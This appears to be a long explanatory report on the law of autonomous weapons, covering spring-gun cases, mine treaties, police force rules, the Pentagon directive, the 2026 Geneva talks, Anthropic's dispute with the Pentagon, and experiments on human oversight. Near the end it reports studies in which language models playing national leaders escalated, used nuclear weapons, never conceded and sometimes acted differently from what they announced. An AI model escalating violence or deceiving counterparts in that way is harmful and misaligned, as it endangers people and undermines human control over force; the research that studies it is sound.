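The best-known American case is Katko v. Briney. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse in Iowa that intruders had broken into for years. In 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom door. Edward Briney first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko, who was looking for old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $30,000, and the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the award in 1971 even though Katko had pleaded guilty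 to theft. The court relied on a rule from legal textbooks that owners may use such a gun only against someone they could lawfully have injured in the same way in person.

This rule could be called the presence test. It is easy to state, but it allows a spring gun that happens to shoot someone the owner could lawfully have shot in person. If a murderer had opened the bedroom door, the Brineys might have had a defence, even though the gun would also have fired at a child or a firefighter.

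In People v. Ceballos (1974), a man had rigged a pistol to his garage door, and it shot an unarmed 16-year-old in the face. California's Supreme Court held that he could not lawfully have shot the boy in person either. It also rejected the presence test for criminal cases, because someone who is present may realise that deadly force isn't needed, while mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion". On the court's view, a device can be unlawful even where a person would have been allowed to shoot.

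None of these courts had trouble deciding whom to hold responsible, because a spring gun is so simple that whoever set it knew what it would do. Writers on autonomous weapons, by contrast, worry about a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no person can fairly be blamed.

### Mines at sea and on land

After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, drifting mines kept sinking ships that had taken no part in the fighting. Governments responded with Hague Convention VIII of 1907, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose. States must also take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, and announce the danger zones as soon as military needs permit.

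The 1907 treaty therefore accepts that no person chooses a mine's victim, but only for a limited time or in a known place. The International Court of Justice applied the treaty's principles in 1986, when it found that the United States had broken humanitarian law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning ships. A warning is more useful at sea than it was in Ilott's wood, because a captain who knows about a minefield can sail around it.

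States went further on land with the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines. It defines these as mines designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". A Claymore, a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful under the treaty if a soldier watches the path and presses the switch. The same mine is unlawful with a tripwire, because the victim then sets it off.

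The Ottawa Convention is closer to Ceballos than to Katko. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier on sight, so an army that mined a path used only by enemy troops might pass the presence test. The treaty bans the mine anyway, because a farmer can set it off as easily as a soldier can, and it may still be there thirty years later.

More than 160 states joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw. They had accepted the ban when they felt fairly safe, so it is unclear how many states would keep to a similar ban on autonomous weapons if they expected an invasion.

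### Police force and the reasonable officer

American police work under a detailed form of the presence test. In 1974 a Memphis officer shot and killed Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old running from a burglary, as he tried to climb a fence. The US Supreme Court held in Tennessee v. Garner (1985) that police may not kill a suspect merely to stop an escape. Before using deadly force, an officer must have probable cause to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others, and must give a warning where feasible.

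Graham v. Connor (1989) covers all force used by police, including Tasers and handcuffs. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried out of a shop because the queue was too long. An officer found this suspicious, and police injured Graham while holding him. The Supreme Court held that judges must ask what a "reasonable officer on the scene" would have done. They consider how serious the crime was and whether the suspect posed an immediate threat, resisted or fled. They must also allow for the split-second decisions officers often have to make.

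Suppose a police department sends out an armed search drone, and its software shoots a man holding a metal pipe. A court could ask what a reasonable officer would have done on seeing the man, but no officer was there to see him. It could instead examine the officer who launched the drone, who had no belief about this man at the time. Garner requires probable cause about a particular suspect, so the launch would almost certainly fail the test. In the invented example of the school gun detector, only 0.4 per cent of the software's alarms were real, and no court would accept those odds as grounds for shooting someone.

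The result might be different if police knew exactly who was inside a building. If a gunman had killed several people and was alone in a room, an officer could set a machine to fire when the gunman appeared at the window. The officer would have chosen the target and left only the timing to the machine. The remaining danger is that the machine would shoot the gunman if he came to the window to surrender.

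Two other Supreme Court cases are relevant to machines that use force, although neither involved a machine that made decisions. In Brower v. County of Inyo (1989), police had parked a lorry across a dark road, and a fleeing driver hit it and died. The Court held that police "seize" a person under the Constitution when they stop him with something they put in place for that purpose, even if no officer touches him. If a police drone shot the wrong man, that would therefore probably count as a seizure, because police intended the drone to stop somebody. It probably would not be a seizure if the drone fell on a passer-by after a motor failure. The Court gave the similar example of an empty police car whose brake slips, which may be grounds for an ordinary injury claim but isn't a seizure.

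In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that judges should look only at the moment of threat just before an officer fires. Judges must also consider the relevant events that led up to it. For a machine, almost all the human decisions come earlier, when people choose the target profile, test the software and pick the place to use it. Under the rejected rule, a police department could have argued that those decisions were irrelevant.

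### Warnings, and officers who are in no danger

A drone can easily play a recorded warning, but the warning is useful only if the person has time to obey and the drone can detect that he has. He might drop the gun, raise his hands, or fail to react because he is deaf or speaks another language. A human officer can misread all of these too, but can also shout again. A sign at the edge of a park warning of armed drones would be even less useful, because it would repeat the mistake of Ilott v Wilkes.

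The UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) are stricter than American law. Under them, police should identify themselves and give a clear warning with enough time for the person to respond, unless this would endanger someone or be clearly pointless. They may intentionally kill only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Governments should also carefully evaluate less-lethal weapons and control their use. The principles are not a treaty, so no court has to apply them, but human rights bodies often use them to interpret binding treaties.

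Both sets of rules allow an officer who is in no danger to use deadly force to protect other people. When Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, they could argue that he still threatened officers nearby. But an officer at a safe distance cannot claim self-defence, and often cannot claim that there was no time to think.

If the suspect shoots at the robot, he is threatening property. The spring-gun cases strongly suggest that police should not kill him to save a machine, however expensive. A department might reply that the robot is all that keeps him away from a hostage, and in that case the danger to the hostage would justify the force.

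North Dakota's 2025 law on police drones and robots avoids many of these problems by requiring a human to control the weapon directly. In most other places, a court would have to apply rules written for officers who are at the scene.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

In war, soldiers may legally kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, so the police rules don't apply. International humanitarian law limits attacks mainly through three rules, set out in most detail in a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified that treaty but accepts the basic rules as binding.

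- Distinction: attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and may not attack a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.
- Proportionality: they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it would break the other rules.

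The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia where a Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026 could have been a lawful target if it supplied the Ukrainian army. The attackers would still have had to weigh the expected deaths against the value of destroying the fuel. They would also have had to consider simple ways to reduce the harm, such as attacking at night, when fewer people were buying petrol.

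None of these rules expressly requires a human to choose each target, but proportionality and precaution depend on what someone expects or notices. If a bus drives up beside a rocket launcher, a drone pilot can see it and wait. If a search drone with no link to its user finds the same launcher, the user can't see the bus, so its presence cannot "become apparent" to them.

Suppose a civilian vehicle is close enough to be hit in 10 per cent of strikes. A commander who sends 20 unlinked drones, each of which finds a launcher, should expect about two strikes to endanger a vehicle. The commander might decide that this isn't excessive for 20 launchers. But under the rule on precaution, it also matters whether piloted drones could feasibly have done the job and waited for the road to clear. That may not be feasible if their links are jammed.

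Defenders of such weapons can compare them to artillery shells, which a crew can't call back either. The comparison is reasonable for a drone that searches a small area for two minutes, but it weakens as the flight gets longer, because the commander's information gets older and the drone may find targets nobody had in mind.

Governments disagree about whether the existing law is enough. In a joint appeal in 2023, the UN and the Red Cross wrote that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how the general rules apply to autonomous weapons. The head of the Red Cross argued in a speech that losing human control would endanger people's ability to make the judgements the law requires (*ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*, republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Russia considers the existing rules sufficient. This view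 is legally possible because the rules apply to every weapon, but it does little to help a commander decide how long a drone with no communications link may search.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon's directive, DoDD 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the area, the time and the target profile, and then let the weapon pick the targets. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive sets no minimum time for a decision.

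Most of the directive is about what must happen before anyone uses the weapon:

1. Developers test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
2. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the state of the system, and have clear procedures for switching it on and off.
3. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander and operator intended.
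4. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development, and review them again before soldiers receive them.

The main exemption from the senior review is for supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or mass attack. To qualify, they must fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. The exemption resembles the one in the English Act of 1827, which also let a device guard a place with people in it at a time of danger. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

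The limits on time and area are the directive's most useful feature because they make a commander's advance judgement believable. If a drone may search only one valley for ten minutes, the commander has little to guess. But the directive doesn't say how large the area may be, and it's an internal policy, so a defense secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

Congress requires the Pentagon to notify it of changes to the directive, and a December 2024 law added regular reports, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, President Trump set a deadline of 3 September for updating the directive, but no revised version seems to have been published. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains.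 That made the directive more important, because under such contracts only the law and the Pentagon's own rules limit how the military uses the software.

### Meaningful human control as a legal standard

Many governments and campaigners want a stricter standard called meaningful human control. The British group Article 36 popularized the phrase in 2013. It usually means that a person has enough knowledge, time and power to make the real decision about a use of force. No treaty in force uses the phrase, and supporters of the standard disagree about how much control is enough.

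| Situation | "Appropriate" human judgement | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx fires at a missile over open sea | Yes | Probably, because the crew knows what it will hit and can switch it off |
| A Patriot crew has one minute and little information | Arguably | Probably not |
| An officer approves a name in 20 seconds | The directive doesn't cover this software unless it is part of a weapon | Probably not |
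| An unlinked drone searches a valley for ten minutes | Possibly, after senior review | Disputed |

The third row matters most for the standard's usefulness. A 20-second check would satisfy a rule that only requires a human to approve the attack, and meaningful human control is supposed to prevent this. But "meaningful" is hard to enforce, because an inspector can check that a weapon has a cancel button but can't easily check whether the person next to it understood what was on the screen. North Dakota's rule that a police weapon "cannot be activated autonomously" is narrower and much easier to test.

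The United States has resisted the word "control" and prefers "judgment". A commander who launches a drone with no communications link after careful planning has used judgment but cannot control it after launch, so the choice of word could decide whether the drone is lawful. Diplomats at the CCW have tried to include both words, in drafts that mention "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

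### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States met in Geneva from 16 November to the early morning of 21 November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They agreed to have a group of government experts draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states will decide after the drafting is finished whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

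The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that favoured negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to it. Jurist lists Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand as leading the push for a binding protocol. In October, a group of 50 states that included France, Germany and Italy had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The UK did not join them.

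But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text got weaker during the week.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
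| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate" an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States. His account of the last night is mostly about Russia, which reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia had also blocked the agenda on the first day. It argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests.

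The United States wanted voluntary norms and would largely leave each state to set its own controls. The Pentagon directive is consistent with this position, since it is a control the United States set for itself, but other countries have no say in it and can't rely on it lasting.

The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. In an earlier speech, its president called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would cover a Kargu-2 attacking soldiers but not a Phalanx firing at a missile. The Ottawa Convention made a similar distinction between mines set off by people and mines set off by vehicles.

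Descriptions of the outcome vary widely. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) has the gloomiest headline, while the Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, told reporters that the deal proved diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results". In The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), an unnamed diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the deal "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's view seems the most accurate, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument by a particular date, but Russia or the United States can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

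Some campaigners and former officers now want to negotiate outside the CCW so that no single state has a veto. The Ottawa Convention is a good precedent. In 1996 CCW members could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, and Canada then invited willing governments to write a stricter treaty, which they finished the following year.

A treaty of this kind would not bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons unless they chose to join. The Red Cross president argues that humanitarian treaties influence arms makers and governments even when some states stay out. That probably happened with landmines for about 25 years, but recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that the influence is weaker when countries feel threatened. Mines also gave armies a fairly small advantage. If autonomous drones decide battles, it will be harder to persuade anyone to give them up.

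### Whether a supplier can set limits

A company that sells software to an army could try to restrict its use by contract, without a treaty. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried this. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans.

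On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth then designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was about who sets the limits rather than about a particular weapon.

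The government used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Anthropic (2026) sets out the difference in its appeal brief.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | In March, a judge blocked the designation for the time being | In April, the court refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | On 27 August, the judge set the designation aside | On 25 September, the court upheld it by 2 votes to 1 |
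| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing |

The California judge, Rita Lin, also considered orders that went well beyond ending a contract. According to her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the president and Hegseth had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently, and had banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. The government produced documents to justify this, but Lin wrote that "the record is slim". Anthropic had complained in the California lawsuit that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

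The government's lawyers had described the ban more narrowly in court. According to Wiley Connect's *ICYMI*, a law firm's note, they said military contractors could still use Claude for other work.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job, according to Krumins and Ligon's summary of the decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a fair reason for an army to be careful about a supplier, and also a reason not to let such a model choose whom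 to kill.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the best practical case for the government. A company may criticise the government or refuse to sell to it, but a military that depends on a product needs to know that the maker won't later restrict a lawful use. This concern is reasonable, since a commander can't renegotiate a contract during an operation. But it is mainly an argument for choosing another supplier, and doesn't by itself justify labelling the company a security risk.

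Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that the law requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

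Both courts were reviewing what the government did to a company that said no, so neither had to decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful. While the Washington ruling stands, an American supplier can still write limits into its terms, but it risks losing its military business and getting a damaging label. A large company with many civilian customers may be able to withstand that, but a small drone maker that sells only to the Pentagon probably can't.

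Anthropic's limit covered only weapons that use lethal force autonomously, so it apparently would not have stopped an army from using Claude to recommend targets, as long as an officer approved each one. A supplier that wanted to prevent 20-second approvals would need terms on how people must check the software's output, and a way to find out whether they complied.

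## Experiments and surveys on human oversight of force

Rules that keep a human in the loop assume that the human will notice when the machine is wrong. Accident inquiries and court files describe many people who didn't notice, but rarely show what those people would have done without the machine. Experimenters can find out, because they choose who gets a computer's advice and when that advice is wrong. But they have to use volunteers and invented targets.

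### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the computer's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Skitka studied the errors people make when using automation. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. Skitka warned these students that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions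 for another six.

| | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |
| Events missed, of the six that the computer did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.9 | None given |

The students followed nearly two-thirds of the computer's wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed every one. On average, they also underestimated the computer's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

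In the experiment reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students with a computer did better over all 100 events than students without one, because the computer was usually right. The unaided students did better only on the events where it failed. However, the paper summarized the research as showing that people without a computer outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the gap should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

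### Second reviewers, warnings and training

Skitka tested whether a second reviewer would reduce errors, using another 144 students who worked either alone or in pairs. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students who worked alone. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the computer's instructions made no difference, and telling students that they must check every instruction had no clear effect.

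The only remedy that worked was teaching students about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

The test was a little unfair to the pairs, because the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. A reviewer with nothing else to do might have caught more. But real reviewers often have other work too, so the result is a reason to doubt safeguards that mainly add signatures, such as the three sign-offs Detroit's police now require for a face match.

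Another common proposal is to hold people accountable for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this with pilots used to computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots remembered seeing evidence that had not been there. An officer who sincerely tells an inquiry that he checked the screen could be making the same mistake.

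### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, came closer to a decision on force. They ran the experiment with 135 university students and then with 423 American adults online. To make people take it seriously, they showed pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. Each person then judged 12 targets:

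1. Eight aerial photographs flash past, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carry a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilians.
2. One photograph reappears without its symbol, and the person says which symbol it had.
3. A robot agrees or disagrees. It has described itself as able to make mistakes, but the person doesn't know that its answers are random.
4. The person answers again, then fires a missile or withdraws.

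| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After the robot disagreed with them, the online adults were less accurate than a coin toss. If a person is right 65% of the time, a robot giving random advice is wrong in 65% of its disagreements with that person, so switching to its answer is usually a mistake. The robot disagreed on only half the targets, so the loss of accuracy over the whole task was about half as large as the table suggests.

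The robot's appearance mattered little. The students followed a life-size robot about as often as one on a screen. Online, people changed 65% of their answers when a plain machine disagreed with them in a text box, compared with 68% when a talking humanoid did. People who thought the robot was intelligent followed it more.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that people might have realized that a robot that disagreed with them half the time was faulty. That seems a lot to expect from 12 targets, especially as the participants never learned which answers were correct. A student who was right 72% of the time would disagree with a random robot on about six targets and with a robot that was right 90% of the time on about four, too small a difference to tell the robots apart reliably. Participants who deferred to the robot had also been unsure of their answers, rating their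 confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who did not.

The symbol had vanished, so people could check the robot's answer only against their memory. A Patriot crew with one minute and a poor picture of the sky is in a similar position. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, however, could have checked and didn't. An officer who approves a name without reading the available intelligence file is more like them.

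One mildly reassuring result is that people who first saw civilians were less willing to change their minds than people who first saw enemies, so the robot was less likely to talk people into killing than out of it.

To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see the advice, and showing it only if they ask. Similar measures worked in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but Holbrook's team did not test them on decisions to kill. A delay would be of little use against a missile seconds away, though it could easily fit into the hours between an alert and an air strike.

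### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in training.

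People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this by the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

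The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the neat curve suggests. A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. Most people also did little better than chance. In practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 aircraft right out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is more or less guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the sample included very few experts.

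### The same test at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

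Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in practice against 52% for the civilians, and people who can identify an aircraft themselves need less advice. The adjustment for skill should account for some of this, but it relies on only five practice rounds. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

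People can make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The crew of USS Vincennes did something similar when they believed a sailor's report of a descent instead of the ship's own data. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians both rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that this was far more common than accepting bad advice. The figure is probably much too high, because the results seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, who had nothing to change. The design would give 236 cadets about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the results cover 516.

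### Stakes, pressure and rare mistakes

No lives were at stake in these experiments, and most participants were members of the public or students. It is unclear which way this distorts the results. An officer who knows that a family may be in the building might check more carefully than a student looking for a vanished symbol. But the officer might also be tired or frightened, and Holbrook and colleagues admit that their task was not particularly stressful.

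The experiments probably make human oversight look more reliable than it is, because the advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong about as often as it was right. Real software is usually much more accurate, and reviewers who have seen a thousand correct labels have little reason to expect a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when the machine is consistently accurate.

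Even so, better software can be worth having. In this invented example, the reviewer becomes much less vigilant as the software improves:

| | Weak software | Good software |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 1,000 targets | 100 | 10 |
| Share of mistakes that the reviewer catches | 50% | 10% |
| Mistakes that get through | 50 | 9 |

The good software leads to far fewer wrong strikes, although its reviewer is almost useless. An army could reasonably prefer it, but shouldn't describe the reviewer as an important safeguard. The advantage disappears if the army uses the software to attack ten times as many targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American targeting program, Maven Smart System, let about 20 people match the performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each person handles far more targets, they have less time to check each one.

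The experiments also leave out commanders. A volunteer can reject the advice without displeasing a superior, whereas Israeli officers who described 20-second checks said their superiors wanted more targets. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick checks are probably wrong, and argue that Israel's use of the software reflected how much uncertainty its commanders accepted. They also point out that an army could order its staff to trust software more than they should. An officer who obeyed would not be showing automation bias, and training the officer to be more sceptical would not solve the problem.

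People's stated views of machines are a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a robot's advice on military moral dilemmas, participants often said they didn't trust its moral judgement, and none reported following it blindly. Skitka's students also doubted their computer but followed it anyway. People may be more willing to defer to a machine about what a picture shows than about whether an attack is right. But if the machine is wrong about the picture, the wrong person can be killed even when a human makes the moral judgement.

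### Language models in simulated crises

In other experiments, no human reviews the decision. Researchers have language models, the software behind chatbots, play national leaders in a crisis and choose how much force to use.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues tested five language models that are now several generations old. In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%. One reason it generated was "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera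 and colleagues presented the work as an illustration, because the wording of the instructions could affect the results.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

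| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack, or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear wars it chose | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All-out nuclear wars caused by the accident rule | 0 | 0 | 2 |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2's behavior varied most with the situation. It used nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, where it also won far more often. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem much more restrained than it was.

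Under the accident rule, the program occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one to imitate the confusion of war. This turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, a final nuclear warning and a large but limited nuclear campaign, into all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne counted these wars as part of the model's behaviour. Payne states several times that GPT-5.2 didn't choose them, but some of the totals include them. The objection may also apply to other results, because accidents happened in 86% of the games and always made the action more violent.

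The game's design also makes the lack of concessions less surprising. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and some instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A real leader who backs down may lose an election or some territory, but the country can still survive. Payne did not include human players for comparison but cites an earlier study in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

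Press reports somewhat overstated how often the models de-escalated. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) said that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. In Payne's results, that figure also covers responses to threats and displays of nuclear force. After moves at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time.

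Armies can use such models without letting them decide anything. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a war game in which people played NATO members against a Russian side run by AI. NSI found that the AI could remain an effective opponent and put pressure on the human players. This use is sensible because even an opponent that escalates too readily can give people good practice.

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Rivera and colleagues raise a more realistic danger, that leaders come to rely on a model's advice and carry it out with little thought. Neither experiment tested this, because neither gave a human leader the chance to refuse the advice. Combining Payne's crises with Holbrook's method would be a good way to find out how often people would refuse.

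### Public opinion on autonomous weapons

Ordinary people have mixed feelings about AI. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 73% agreed that it has many beneficial uses and 43% that it is dangerous. About 46% thought it more accurate than humans on balance. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic than civilians their age about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful of its accuracy. This fits their behaviour in the aircraft test, where they paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested.

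In an Ipsos poll of 28 countries, published in 2021 for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, 61% opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 21% supported it. But in experiments with American respondents, Horowitz (2016) found that opposition fell when people read that the weapons would protect their own troops or that other countries had them. An army that wanted autonomous weapons would probably use both arguments, so a poll taken in peacetime may overstate how firmly the public would resist.

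Films may also affect attitudes. Young and Carpenter (2018) found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The films could have caused the opposition, or people who already worried about such machines could have chosen to watch more of the films.

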